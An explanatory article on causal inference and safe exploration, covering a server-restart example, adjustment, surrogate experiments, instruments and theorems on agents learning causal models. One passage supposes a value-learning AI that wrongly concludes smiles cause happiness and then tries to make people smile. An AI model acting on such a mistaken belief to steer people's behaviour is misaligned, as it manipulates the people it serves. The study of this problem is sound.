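# Restricting exploration and learning which actions cause outcomes

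## Levers, correlates and limits on experiments

An agent pursuing an outcome has to know which of the things it can change would cause that outcome. People and machines usually learn this by trying things. Exploration is restricted when an agent can't try actions freely, either because a mistake would be too serious or because someone has ruled certain actions out. The agent then relies on logged data, which records the actions that other people or an older policy (a rule for choosing actions) chose earlier.

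A lever is a variable that alters the outcome when deliberately changed. A correlate is a variable that varies with the outcome in the data, whether or not changing it would alter the outcome. The two look alike in logged data. Statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy from rewards, both study what an agent can still learn about levers when it is not allowed to experiment.

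### A server and its log

Suppose an agent must decide every hour whether to restart a server. It has a log of 1,000 hours, half of them low-load and half high-load, in which human engineers made the same decision. The engineers restarted the server in 80% of the low-load hours and 20% of the high-load hours. Without a restart, the server stayed healthy in 90% of low-load hours and 50% of high-load hours. With a restart, the figures were 80% and 40%.

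| Hours | Restarts | Healthy after a restart | No restart | Healthy without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| High load | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 360 (72%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

In the bottom row, the server's health rate is 14 percentage points higher with a restart than without one, but in each of the two rows above it, the rate is 10 points lower with a restart. The engineers preferred to restart the server in quiet hours, when it tends to stay healthy regardless, so the bottom row attributes the effect of low load to restarts. An agent that trusted the bottom row and restarted every hour would keep the server healthy 60% of the time, compared with 65% under the engineers and 70% with no restarts.

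Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher acceptance rate overall although four of the six largest departments accepted women at a higher rate. Choosing which row to believe requires a claim about what causes what, which a table of frequencies does not contain. Berkeley applicants chose their department, so gender may have affected admission partly through that choice, and comparing only within departments would leave that part out. In the restart example, load comes before the restart and is not affected by it, so comparing at equal load leaves out none of the restart's effect.

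### Seeing and doing

A causal graph represents causal claims with arrows. Here, one arrow runs from load to restart, because the engineers looked at the load before deciding whether to restart. The other two run from load to health and from restart to health. Load is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, which makes them correlate even if the action has no effect.

The graph represents a structural causal model, a list of assignments that works like a short program. The program draws the load, sets the restart from the load and some chance, then sets health from the load and the restart. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the program, this means replacing the line that computes X with one that sets X to the constant x.

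*Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses a toy population to show the difference between setting X to x and observing that X = x. Half the people exercise, and none of them are overweight or have heart disease. Among the rest, a third are overweight and, independently, a third have heart disease. Heart disease therefore affects one person in six overall, but one in three of those who are overweight. If we change the program that generates the population so that everyone is overweight, the overall rate is still one in six. Weight is therefore only a correlate of heart disease in this population, and the lever for changing the rate is exercise.

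For the server, the log gives P(healthy | restart) = 72%, whereas P(healthy | do(restart)) = 60%. If the log records the confounder Z, an agent can compute the second kind of quantity from the log alone:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

This is the adjustment formula. The plain conditional probability has the same form but uses P(Z = z | X = x) as its weights. Load was low in 80% of the hours with a restart, so the success rate in the log for those hours is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. Adjustment uses the share of low load among all hours, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The same calculation for hours without a restart gives 70%, so restarting again lowers the success rate by 10 points.

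Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that the log must contain each action under each value of the confounder. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic without overlap. Patients' ages are scored from 0 to 1 and spread evenly over that range. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if the age score is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the clinic's records show no recoveries under treatment 0 and a 37.5% recovery rate under treatment 1. If all patients received the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and only 30% under treatment 1. A privacy rule hides the patients' ages, but disclosing them would not make adjustment possible, because no patient under 0.8 ever received treatment 0.

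Adjusting for every available variable is also unsafe. Suppose restarts cause damage by dropping open connections, and the log counts dropped connections. Comparing only hours with equal counts would hide the damage, because the count is a mediator, a variable on the path from restart to health. Or suppose staff file a ticket after every restart and every failure. Among hours with a ticket, all those without a restart have failures, so restarts look beneficial. The ticket is a collider, a common effect of restarts and failures, and selecting on it creates a spurious correlation between them.

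### When nobody recorded the load

If the log has no load column, only the bottom row remains, and at least two explanations fit it. Either the server behaves as described above, or load is irrelevant and a restart raises health from 58% to 72%. Another million hours of the same log would not show which is correct. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the permitted kind, together with the stated assumptions, would be enough to compute it, so the effect of a restart is not identifiable from this log.

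A repair's effect can sometimes be estimated even when a confounder is missing from the data. Microsoft faced a very similar choice in its cloud. When a machine stops sending its regular signal, a controller either reboots it or moves its virtual machines, which carry the customers' work, to another machine. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deoxys*, wanted to learn which repair causes less downtime, and judged that randomising repairs across many machines would be too risky. No log records a failing machine's full condition. But the old policy chose repairs from recorded diagnostic signals, with some randomness, so the hidden condition could influence the choice only through those signals, and adjusting for them removes the confounding. There are too many signals to tabulate, so Deoxys uses them to predict both the downtime and the repair, then relates the errors in the downtime predictions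 to the errors in the repair predictions.

Average downtime fell by 53% compared with the old policy. The reasoning behind the adjustment depends on the old decision-maker being a program with known inputs. The server example involves human engineers, who may restart a server for a reason that no log records, such as a fan that sounds wrong.

### What a coin toss buys

Randomising the action solves this problem. If the agent tosses a fair coin each hour and restarts on heads, the load cannot influence the decision, so hours with and without a restart will have the same mix of loads, apart from chance differences. The new log would show about 60% healthy with restarts and 70% without, even if nobody had recorded the load or thought of it.

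To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs roughly 350 hours with a restart and 350 without, or about a month in total. The 350 restarts cause about 35 more unhealthy hours than never restarting would. These figures treat the hours as independent, although a bad restart may well make the next hour unhealthy too. The engineers also restarted half the time, so the experiment adds no unhealthy hours compared with their practice. The agent cannot know any of this beforehand, since it is trying to measure the harm of a restart.

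Companies do sometimes run such experiments. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) report in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* that Narya, an adaptive system in Microsoft's cloud, cut interruptions by 26% compared with the earlier fixed strategy. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes how Narya improves its repairs through randomised comparisons and bandit models, which increasingly choose actions that do well while still trying others. Even Zhang and colleagues, who would not randomise repairs, split machines between the old policy and the new one to compare them. That kind of test shows how well a whole policy works, but not which of its actions are responsible.

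Exploration means taking an action partly for what it will teach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made "safe exploration" a named problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, by listing it among five research problems about accidents. Common methods explore without regard to danger. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random in a small fraction of cases, and R-max assumes that anything untried is good. In a video game the worst result is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

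For causal learning, epsilon-greedy is a slow randomised trial. If the server agent acts at random in one hour out of twenty and marks those hours in its log, it collects the 700 random hours it needs in about 19 months.

### Rules that limit exploration

A safety constraint limits which actions an agent may take while learning, or how much harm it may risk. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden actions. Amodei and colleagues mention helicopters with a hard-coded routine that takes over near the ground, and note that such lists work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

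A ban also affects what the agent can learn. Suppose restarts are forbidden at high load, and the agent decides by coin toss at low load. Restarts are then followed by health 80% of the time, and hours without a restart 63% of the time, because all the high-load hours are in the second group. The ban has reintroduced the confounding that the coin toss was meant to remove, and the false advantage of restarting has grown from 14 points to 17. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls correlations policy confounding when they arise because an agent's own behaviour restricts what it sees. If the agent can see the load, it can compare low-load hours with each other and find that restarting lowers the chance of health by 10 points there. It learns nothing about restarts at high load unless it can infer something from a permitted action such as rerouting traffic (a surrogate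 experiment).

Other constraints put a cap on harm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven versions. The most popular gives each step a cost c and requires the expected discounted total to stay under a threshold ξ:

E[Σ_h γ^h c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ ξ

Here s_h and a_h are the situation and the action at step h, and γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. If we ignore the discount, give each unhealthy hour a cost of 1, and allow an average of 260 in a 720-hour month, the coin toss passes with an expected 252 and restarting every hour fails with 288. A policy can meet the average limit and still have a terrible month, so stricter versions require the total to stay under the threshold with certainty, or limit the cost at every step. No policy for this server could guarantee any such limit on unhealthy hours, because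 the server sometimes fails whatever the agent does. Guaranteed limits are better suited to costs that the agent controls, such as the number of restarts. Another version caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an agent that keeps the expected number to 0.01 also keeps the probability to at most 1%.

A floor on performance requires the agent to do nearly as well as a baseline policy, such as at least 95% as well as the engineers. They kept the server healthy 65% of the time, so the floor is just under 62%. Applying it means predicting whether a new policy will meet it, so the floor protects the server only as well as the causal estimate behind that prediction. If load is unrecorded, the obvious prediction is 72% for restarting every hour and 58% for never restarting. The floor would then allow hourly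 restarts, which really yield 60%, and rule out never restarting, which really yields 70%.

The last main type is deferral to a mentor, a trusted human or policy to whom the agent can hand a decision. Amodei and colleagues saw difficulties with human mentors, since exploratory actions may come too often or too fast for people to judge, and the agent has to recognise which of its actions are risky. Deferral also makes whatever the mentor noticed before deciding a possible confounder in the agent's future data, unless someone records it.

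Real designs combine these rules. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a repair agent for a test application of 41 linked services. The agent can carry out a repair, wait for more evidence, do nothing or call a human. It learns only from logs, because trying an untested repair might cause an outage. They set a 10% cap on false repairs, which are repairs that fail or make matters worse. The measured rate was 11.2%, slightly over the cap but well below the 18.3% of a fixed rulebook, and the agent passed 36.5% of its decisions to humans. The log was better suited to this kind of learning than most, because its simulated operators picked actions at random a quarter of the time and so recorded the results of many experiments the agent was not allowed to run.

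### Three meanings of "conservative"

Writers call an agent conservative for three different reasons: it avoids uncertain actions, it values actions pessimistically, or it stays close to past behaviour. The agent of Dai and colleagues does the first two. Five separately trained predictors estimate what a repair will do, and the agent rejects the repair if they disagree too much. A training penalty also lowers the estimated value of repairs that are rare in the log. This is a form of pessimism, which in general means valuing each action by the low end of its uncertainty interval. Deoxys stays close to past behaviour by returning to the old policy when its estimate is both imprecise and near zero.

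The three kinds of agent can act differently after learning from the same data, such as the 1,000-hour log with load missing. An agent that avoids uncertain actions finds 500 examples of each choice, treats neither as uncertain, and restarts. A pessimistic agent compares the low ends of its 95% intervals, about 68% for restarting and 54% for not restarting, so it restarts as well. Both end up at 60% healthy. An agent that copies the engineers' habit of restarting half the time stays at 65%, though it never discovers that 70% was possible.

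More data would not help the pessimist, because the interval measures sampling error and would narrow around the wrong number. Suppose the intervals instead allowed for any possible effect of a hidden cause. In the log, 360 of the 1,000 hours were healthy with a restart, and the effect a restart would have had in the 500 hours without one is unknown, so the interval for always restarting runs from 36% to 86%. The interval for never restarting runs from 29% to 79%. Always restarting still has the higher lower bound. These numbers come from one invented server, and a log with the opposite bias would make caution look better than it is.

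### Smiles and happiness

Alignment researchers met the same difficulty in value learning, where a system learns what people care about by watching them. According to an argument on an online forum, designers have a good reason to let such a system only watch, since its values may still be wrong and it could do damage if it acted. But suppose that happiness depends only on the level of some brain chemical, and that a person smiles whenever the level passes three parts per million. The system sees smiles and reports of happiness occur together, and may conclude that the smiles cause some of the happiness. If it later acts on that belief, it will try to make people smile.

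Readers objected, partly correctly, that observation can do better than this. If the system can measure the chemical, and each of the three variables also has some random variation of its own, then among moments with the same chemical level, a smile carries no further information about happiness. The system can therefore rule out a direct arrow from smiling to happiness. But even without hidden causes, three graphs still fit the data. The chemical may cause both smiles and happiness. Happiness may raise the chemical, which then causes the smile. Or smiling may raise the chemical, which then causes happiness, in which case smiling is still a lever. The order of events might distinguish these graphs. Otherwise, someone has to get people to smile and see whether they become happier, which is the kind of intervention the designers wanted to keep the system from making.

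## Proofs about what can be identified when some experiments are forbidden

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they allow exactly the same observational data, as the three graphs left at the end of the smiling example do. Theorists have worked out which causal facts follow from which kinds of data, and can often say exactly which facts an agent can no longer learn when someone forbids an experiment.

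### Which arrows observation can orient

Even two variables can leave the direction of an arrow open. Here is an invented log of 1,000 server hours:

| | Slow responses | Normal responses |
|---|---|---|
| High memory use | 300 | 100 |
| Low memory use | 100 | 500 |

Perhaps high memory use slows the responses. A program could then make memory use high in 40% of hours, and responses slow in 75% of those hours and in one-sixth of the rest. Or perhaps slow responses make requests pile up in memory. A second program could then make responses slow in 40% of hours, and memory use high in 75% of those hours and in one-sixth of the rest. Both programs produce this table. But if an operator kept memory use low, slow hours would fall from 40% to 17% under the first program and stay at 40% under the second.

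A third variable can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. If power cuts and software bugs are each correlated with crashes but not with each other, crashes must be a collider, with an arrow into it from each of the other two. If crashes were in the middle of a chain, or caused both of the others, power cuts and bugs would be correlated. In the smiling example, smiles and happiness are correlated, so none of the three graphs makes the chemical a collider.

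A collider can also determine the direction of nearby arrows. Suppose repair tickets are correlated with both crashes and power cuts, but once we know whether there was a crash, knowing about power cuts and bugs doesn't help us predict tickets. The arrow must then run from crashes to tickets. If it ran the other way, tickets and power cuts would be separate causes of crashes and so would be uncorrelated.

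Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. Observational data can therefore determine the direction of the arrows into these colliders, and of any other arrow that can't be reversed without creating another collider of this kind or a loop. If three variables are all directly linked to each other, six graphs fit the data, and observation can't determine the direction of any arrow.

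### What stays open after a ban

An experiment on a variable reveals the direction of every causal arrow attached to it, because the linked variables that respond are its effects and the rest are its causes. If the agent may not experiment on either of two linked variables, it has to infer the direction of the arrow between them from other arrows, which often isn't possible.

Suppose the designers in the smiling example may ask people to smile, but may not directly alter the chemical or anyone's happiness. If the chemical rises when people smile, then smiling causes the chemical, and the chemical must cause happiness, because the data have already ruled out a collider. This one experiment establishes the direction of both arrows and shows that getting people to smile would make them happier. If the chemical doesn't respond, it must cause the smiles, but its link with happiness could still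 run either way, so the designers would not know whether a drug that raised the chemical would make anyone happier.

The ban leaves more unidentified when three variables A, B and C are all directly linked and the agent may experiment only on A. It can then infer the direction of the arrow between B and C in just two of the six possible graphs, the ones where A comes between them in the causal order. For example, if B causes A and A causes C, then C cannot cause B without creating a loop. In the other four graphs, A causes both or both cause A, so the agent cannot tell whether B causes C or C causes B.

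All this relies on two assumptions. The first, faithfulness, is that variables are uncorrelated only when the graph implies it, never because separate effects happen to cancel. If restarts improved health by freeing memory and damaged it equally by dropping connections, a log that recorded neither memory nor connections would show no correlation between restarts and health. A learner relying on faithfulness would wrongly conclude that restarts have no effect. The second assumption is that the log records every common cause of the variables in it. Without this assumption, the memory table could also be explained by surges of traffic that raise memory use and slow responses, with neither memory use nor response time affecting the other.

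Some conclusions hold even if there are hidden causes. In the example, a hidden variable might explain why power cuts and crashes are correlated, but no hidden variable could be affecting both crashes and tickets. If one were, then among hours with a crash, a power cut would make the hidden cause a less likely explanation for the crash and so would carry information about tickets, but it carries none. Given faithfulness and enough data, an agent that has only observed can therefore know that preventing crashes would reduce tickets. Observation is enough for this only when the surrounding variables form the right pattern.

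### Experimenting on a different variable

An agent that knows the causal graph may still not know how large an effect is. If it is forbidden to experiment on X, it can sometimes experiment on a set of permitted variables Z instead and use the results to compute the effect of X. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the exact conditions under which this is possible. It calls the effect of X on Y z-identifiable if P(y | do(x)) can be computed uniquely from the graph, the observational data and the results of experiments on every subset of Z.

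An effect is z-identifiable if and only if it is identifiable from observation alone, or some subset of Z meets two requirements:

- Every directed path from the subset to Y passes through X.
- The effect of X on Y would be identifiable from observation in a graph without the arrows into the subset.

The second requirement deletes those arrows because an experiment replaces whatever normally determines the variables in the subset.

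Their example is the effect of cholesterol (X) on heart disease (Y). Nobody can set a person's cholesterol directly, but researchers can assign diets (Z) at random. Diet affects cholesterol, which affects heart disease. One hidden cause affects both diet and cholesterol, and another affects both diet and heart disease.

An invented example shows why the log is not enough to find the effect of high cholesterol on heart disease. Suppose half of people have a strong appetite and, independently, half are under stress. Everyone with either trait eats a rich diet, and no one else does. The chance of high cholesterol is 20%, plus 40 points for a rich diet and 20 for a strong appetite. The chance of heart disease is 10%, plus 10 points for high cholesterol and 20 for stress, so the true effect of high cholesterol is 10 points. In the log, people with high cholesterol have heart disease about 14 points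 more often than others. Adjusting for diet gives about 8 points, which is also wrong. Diet is a collider between appetite and stress, so adjusting for it links the two, since people on a rich diet who don't have a strong appetite must be under stress.

If researchers assign the diets, appetite and stress no longer influence them. People with high and low cholesterol on the same assigned diet are then equally likely to be under stress, and their rates of heart disease differ by exactly 10 points. In symbols, the argument takes two steps:

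P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, do(z))

The first step adds do(z), which changes nothing because diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, which is already fixed. The second step replaces do(x) with observing x, because nothing confounds cholesterol and heart disease once the diet is assigned. The final quantity contains no intervention on cholesterol. In principle, assigning a single diet would be enough, as long as the people on it still differed in cholesterol.

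This result can fail if the graph changes slightly. If a hidden gene affects both cholesterol and heart disease, assigning diets does not remove that confounding. If diet also affects the heart directly, the experiment reveals the effect of cholesterol among people assigned to each diet, but calculating the overall effect requires knowing it among people who chose each diet. Experiments on variables downstream of X never make an unidentifiable effect of X identifiable. For example, if an agent may not restart a server and can't identify the effect of restarting from observation, experimenting with dropped connections won't help.

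The steps above use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that these rules are complete for this problem, meaning that if the rules can't derive an answer from the permitted experiments, no other method can derive one from the same graph and data. Their algorithm either returns a formula or shows that none exists.

### Combining several experiments

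A realistic rulebook may allow some experiments separately but not together. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, extended the theory to any collection of experiments, with or without observational data. In one of their examples, researchers want to know how a blood-pressure drug and a diabetes drug together affect heart disease. One trial randomised the first drug and another trial randomised the second, but nobody has tested the combination. Under some graphs the joint effect is

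P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_w P(y | w, do(x₂)) · P(w | do(x₁))

Here w is blood pressure. The trial of the blood-pressure drug shows how it changes blood pressure, and the trial of the diabetes drug shows how heart disease depends on blood pressure in people taking it. Lee and colleagues also give two similar graphs, with slightly different arrows or hidden causes, in which the two trials do not determine the joint effect. So an agent that may test two repairs separately can sometimes safely predict the effect of combining them, but only if its graph is correct.

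A company that always changes two features of its website in the same experiment may learn their joint effect but still be unable to tell what each feature did. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) addresses queries involving experiments that did not measure every variable, which it calls "surrogate outcome" problems. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) covers interventions that follow a rule or involve chance, which are closer to the policies of real agents.

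### A random prompt to restart

In the earlier example of the server whose log omits load, the agent might be forbidden to restart the server but allowed to send the engineers a prompt suggesting a restart. It could toss a coin each hour to decide whether to send one. Economists call this an encouragement design. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives the example of using financial rewards to encourage people to learn about a retirement plan.

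Say the prompt raises the restart rate from 80% to 90% at low load and from 20% to 50% at high load. The agent sees only the averages. Restarts rise from 50% to 70% of hours, and healthy hours fall from 65% to 63%. If the prompt affects health only through restarts, a 20-point rise in restarts caused a 2-point fall in health, and dividing gives the effect of a restart:

(63% − 65%) / (70% − 50%) = −10 percentage points

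This is the true effect, even though nobody recorded load. A variable used this way, such as the prompt, is called an instrument. It must be unrelated to the hidden causes, which the coin toss guarantees, and it must affect the outcome only through the action being studied. If a prompt also led engineers to inspect the server and fix something else, the ratio would be wrong.

Treating the ratio as the average effect of a restart also requires an assumption about how effects vary. Load still confounds restarts with health, so the average effect is not z-identifiable from experiments with prompts. The calculation works here because a restart lowers health by 10 points at either load. Suppose instead that the prompt changed the engineers' decision in 20% of hours, and that a restart lowered health by 10 points in those hours but raised it by 10 points in all the others. Health would still fall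 by 2 points and the ratio would still be −10, but a restart would raise health by 6 points on average. If the prompt never discourages a restart, the ratio does give the average effect in the hours when the prompt changes the decision, but not in the other hours.

Without an assumption such as a constant effect, the agent gets only bounds. In 46% of the hours with a prompt, the engineers restarted the server and it stayed healthy. In another 30% they did not restart it, so nobody knows what a restart would have done. Restarting every hour would therefore keep the server healthy between 46% and 76% of the time. Based on the hours without a prompt, never restarting would keep it healthy between 29% and 79% of the time. The effect of a restart is then between −33 and +47 percentage points, compared with −43 and +57 from the log alone. The new interval is 80 points wide because engineers did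 not restart the server in 30% of the hours with a prompt and did restart it in 50% of the hours without one. If they always restarted when prompted and never otherwise, the interval would shrink to a single number.

In this example, banning direct experiments also makes learning slower and more harmful, because using an instrument requires far more data. The agent has to detect a 2-point change in health instead of a 10-point change. The number of observations required grows with the square of that ratio, so the agent needs about 25 times as many. The direct trial took about 700 hours, while the trial with prompts would take about 17,500, or two years. During that time, the extra restarts would cause about 175 more unhealthy hours than the engineers' usual practice. The direct trial would cause no increase.

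An agent that has learned the effect of an action may still be unable to predict the effect of a policy that only encourages or discourages that action. Pearl, in *Is Scientific Knowledge Useful for Policy Analysis?*, considers a government that knows how strongly smoking causes cancer and wants to predict the effect of a cigarette tax. If places with high taxes also differ in hidden ways that affect cancer, such as diet, knowing the effect of smoking is not enough to identify the effect of the tax. The tax's effect can still be identified if every relationship is linear, because the government can multiply the tax's effect on smoking by smoking's effect on cancer. It can also be identified if smoking has no effect on cancer, because a tax that works only through smoking would then have no effect on cancer either.

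### Why adaptable agents need causal models

An agent that has to cope with a wide enough range of changes cannot avoid the problem by learning to act well without a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their theorem concerns regret, the difference between the average score of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. If an agent keeps its regret low after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment.

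The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. The agent must also handle lotteries between such interventions. It learns which change has occurred, but it is not allowed to retrain or experiment afterwards.

The proof reconstructs the model by asking the agent what it would do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, give a small example with two variables X and Y, each either 0 or 1. Let the agent earn a point when its decision D matches Y. Told that someone has set X to 0, it chooses D = 0. Told that someone has set Y to 1, it chooses D = 1. Now tell it that there will be a lottery: X will be set to 0 with probability q, and otherwise Y will be set to 1. As q rises, the best decision switches from 1 to 0 at the point where Y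 is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

q · P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 1/2

If the agent switches at q = 5/7, then P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) must be 7/10. A similar lottery for X = 1 gives 1/10, so X affects Y. The questioner has learned this without observing X or Y. The full proof applies this procedure to the variables that directly affect the score, then to their causes, and so on until it recovers the whole graph leading to the score.

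The reconstruction is exact if the agent is perfect. When the agent has small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

The theorem makes several further assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, which is true of many prediction tasks. The best policy must depend on the state of the environment, or a single fixed policy would always work. The model must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the score but not its average.

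### What this means for an agent that cannot experiment

The theorem requires an agent's training data and assumptions to contain enough information to identify the causal model. Without that information, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the changes. The agent doesn't have to have done experiments itself.

The memory table shows this. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether responses are slow. As long as nobody intervenes, it can predict "slow" whenever memory use is high and be right 80% of the time, whether high memory use causes slow responses or the reverse. Then someone forces memory use high for a day and tells the agent. If memory use slows responses, 75% of hours will be slow and the agent should predict "slow". If slow responses fill the memory, only 40% will be slow and it should predict "normal". Always predicting "slow" loses 20 percentage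 points of accuracy in the second case, and always predicting "normal" loses 50 in the first. The best mixture predicts "slow" five times in seven and loses about 14 points in either case, and more hours of the same log would not reduce that loss.

The missing information can come from someone else's experiment or from an accident. If engineers fix a network fault that was slowing responses and memory use then falls, the slow responses must have been increasing memory use. Richens and Everitt similarly note that unlabelled data from a changed environment can sometimes reveal the direction of a causal arrow, even though the agent never sees the outcome it has to predict.

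Being free to experiment with its own actions may not be enough for an AI either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows the exact effects of two treatments in its usual patients. Treatment 0 gives a good outcome in 40% of them and treatment 1 in 60%. The AI then meets patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In one causal model that fits all the earlier data, treatment 0 works in 20% of these new patients and treatment 1 in 80%. In another model that fits equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. Bellot and colleagues use this to show that an observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. An AI with only those data would also be unable to tell which treatment is better. Unlimited trials of both treatments in its usual patients would not settle the question,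 because that would require an experiment on blood pressure.

A cautious agent that keeps to familiar conditions may never need to know which of the variables correlated with an outcome also cause it. But if it has learned only by observation, it can't count on those correlations to hold when it acts in a new way or its environment changes.

### Objections and extensions

An online *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* raises two objections. One is that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent learns directly what has changed. A co-author of the paper replied that coping with an unannounced change is harder, so it requires at least as much causal knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must work out their situation from their own history and therefore need to hold that information in memory.

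The other objection is to the word "model", because the theorem shows only that an outsider could reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices. The agent may not contain anything like that graph or use it to plan. This limits what researchers can infer about the agent's internal workings, but it doesn't help an agent that lacks the data, which needs the same information however it stores it.

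The original theorem also excludes the restart problem, because a restart changes the server's health. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. The algorithm in their shorter paper requires a perfectly optimal agent. It also does not recover the probabilities for variables that the decision affects directly, so it would leave out how a restart changes the server's health.

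A related theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in an environment that does not change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made of up to n steps, and an agent whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, an outsider can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

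√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points if the agent is perfect and has goals of 51 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the limit rises to 14 points. But we can't learn anything about the size of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, such as one that decides each hour's restart only by that hour's health.

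Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changes. If memory use and slowness occur at the same moment, an agent that knows how its actions change the two together can plan perfectly without knowing which affects the other. The direction of causation matters once someone else changes one of them.

Later results relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average, and shows that the effects of interventions can still be recovered when the agent sees everything. Even perfect knowledge of those effects is generally not enough to determine counterfactuals, such as whether a server that failed after a restart would also have failed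 without one.

However, competence has to cover the relevant part of the environment. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random actions in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the reconstructed models were still accurate on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that the average can hide gaps, because where an agent does not perform well across a set of goals, more than one model of the environment can explain its behaviour. If a ban has kept an agent from becoming competent in some part of its environment, its good performance elsewhere is no evidence that it knows which actions cause which outcomes in that part.

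## Algorithms that choose few, cheap and permitted experiments

An agent that may run only some experiments has to decide which to run first. In active causal discovery, the agent lists the causal graphs that still fit its data and scores each permitted experiment by how much it should shorten the list. It runs the highest-scoring one, deletes the graphs that the result contradicts, and repeats the process.

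### One round of the loop

Suppose a server's log shows that memory use, slow responses and customers' retries are all correlated, but that memory use tells us nothing more about retries once we know the response time. Three Markov equivalent graphs fit:

- High memory use slows responses, and slow responses cause retries.
- Retries slow responses, and slow responses fill the memory.
- Slow responses cause both high memory use and retries.

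The agent can work out in advance what each experiment might leave:

| Variable changed | Possible result | Graphs left |
|---|---|---|
| Memory use | Response time changes | 1 |
| Memory use | Response time stays the same | 2 |
| Retries | Response time changes | 1 |
| Retries | Response time stays the same | 2 |
| Response time | Only retries change | 1 |
| Response time | Only memory use changes | 1 |
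| Response time | Both change | 1 |

If the three graphs are equally likely, changing either memory use or retries leaves an average of 1.67 possible graphs, while changing the response time always leaves one. The agent should therefore delay some responses and observe the effects. If its designers forbid that, it can start by changing memory use, but it has a two-in-three chance of needing a second experiment.

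*Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of the loop. The agent assigns each causal model a probability and picks the permitted experiment that it expects to give the most information about a chosen question, measured in bits (one bit settles a fair yes-or-no question). If the question is which graph is true, changing the response time gives 1.58 bits and changing memory use gives 0.92. But if the question is only whether memory use affects retries, which it does only in the first graph, either experiment gives 0.92 bits and settles it. The agent could then answer the question just as well if it were forbidden to change the response time. In simulations, the method needed less data when it targeted a specific question than when it tried to learn the whole graph. It assumes no hidden common causes.

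### How many experiments are enough

The hardest graphs to learn are those in which every variable is directly linked to every other, because observation can't determine the direction of any link. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments on single variables are always enough for N variables, if N is more than 2. In the worst case the agent needs all N − 1, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. For example, it may happen to start with the final effect, where no other variable responds, then try the next-to-last, and so on.

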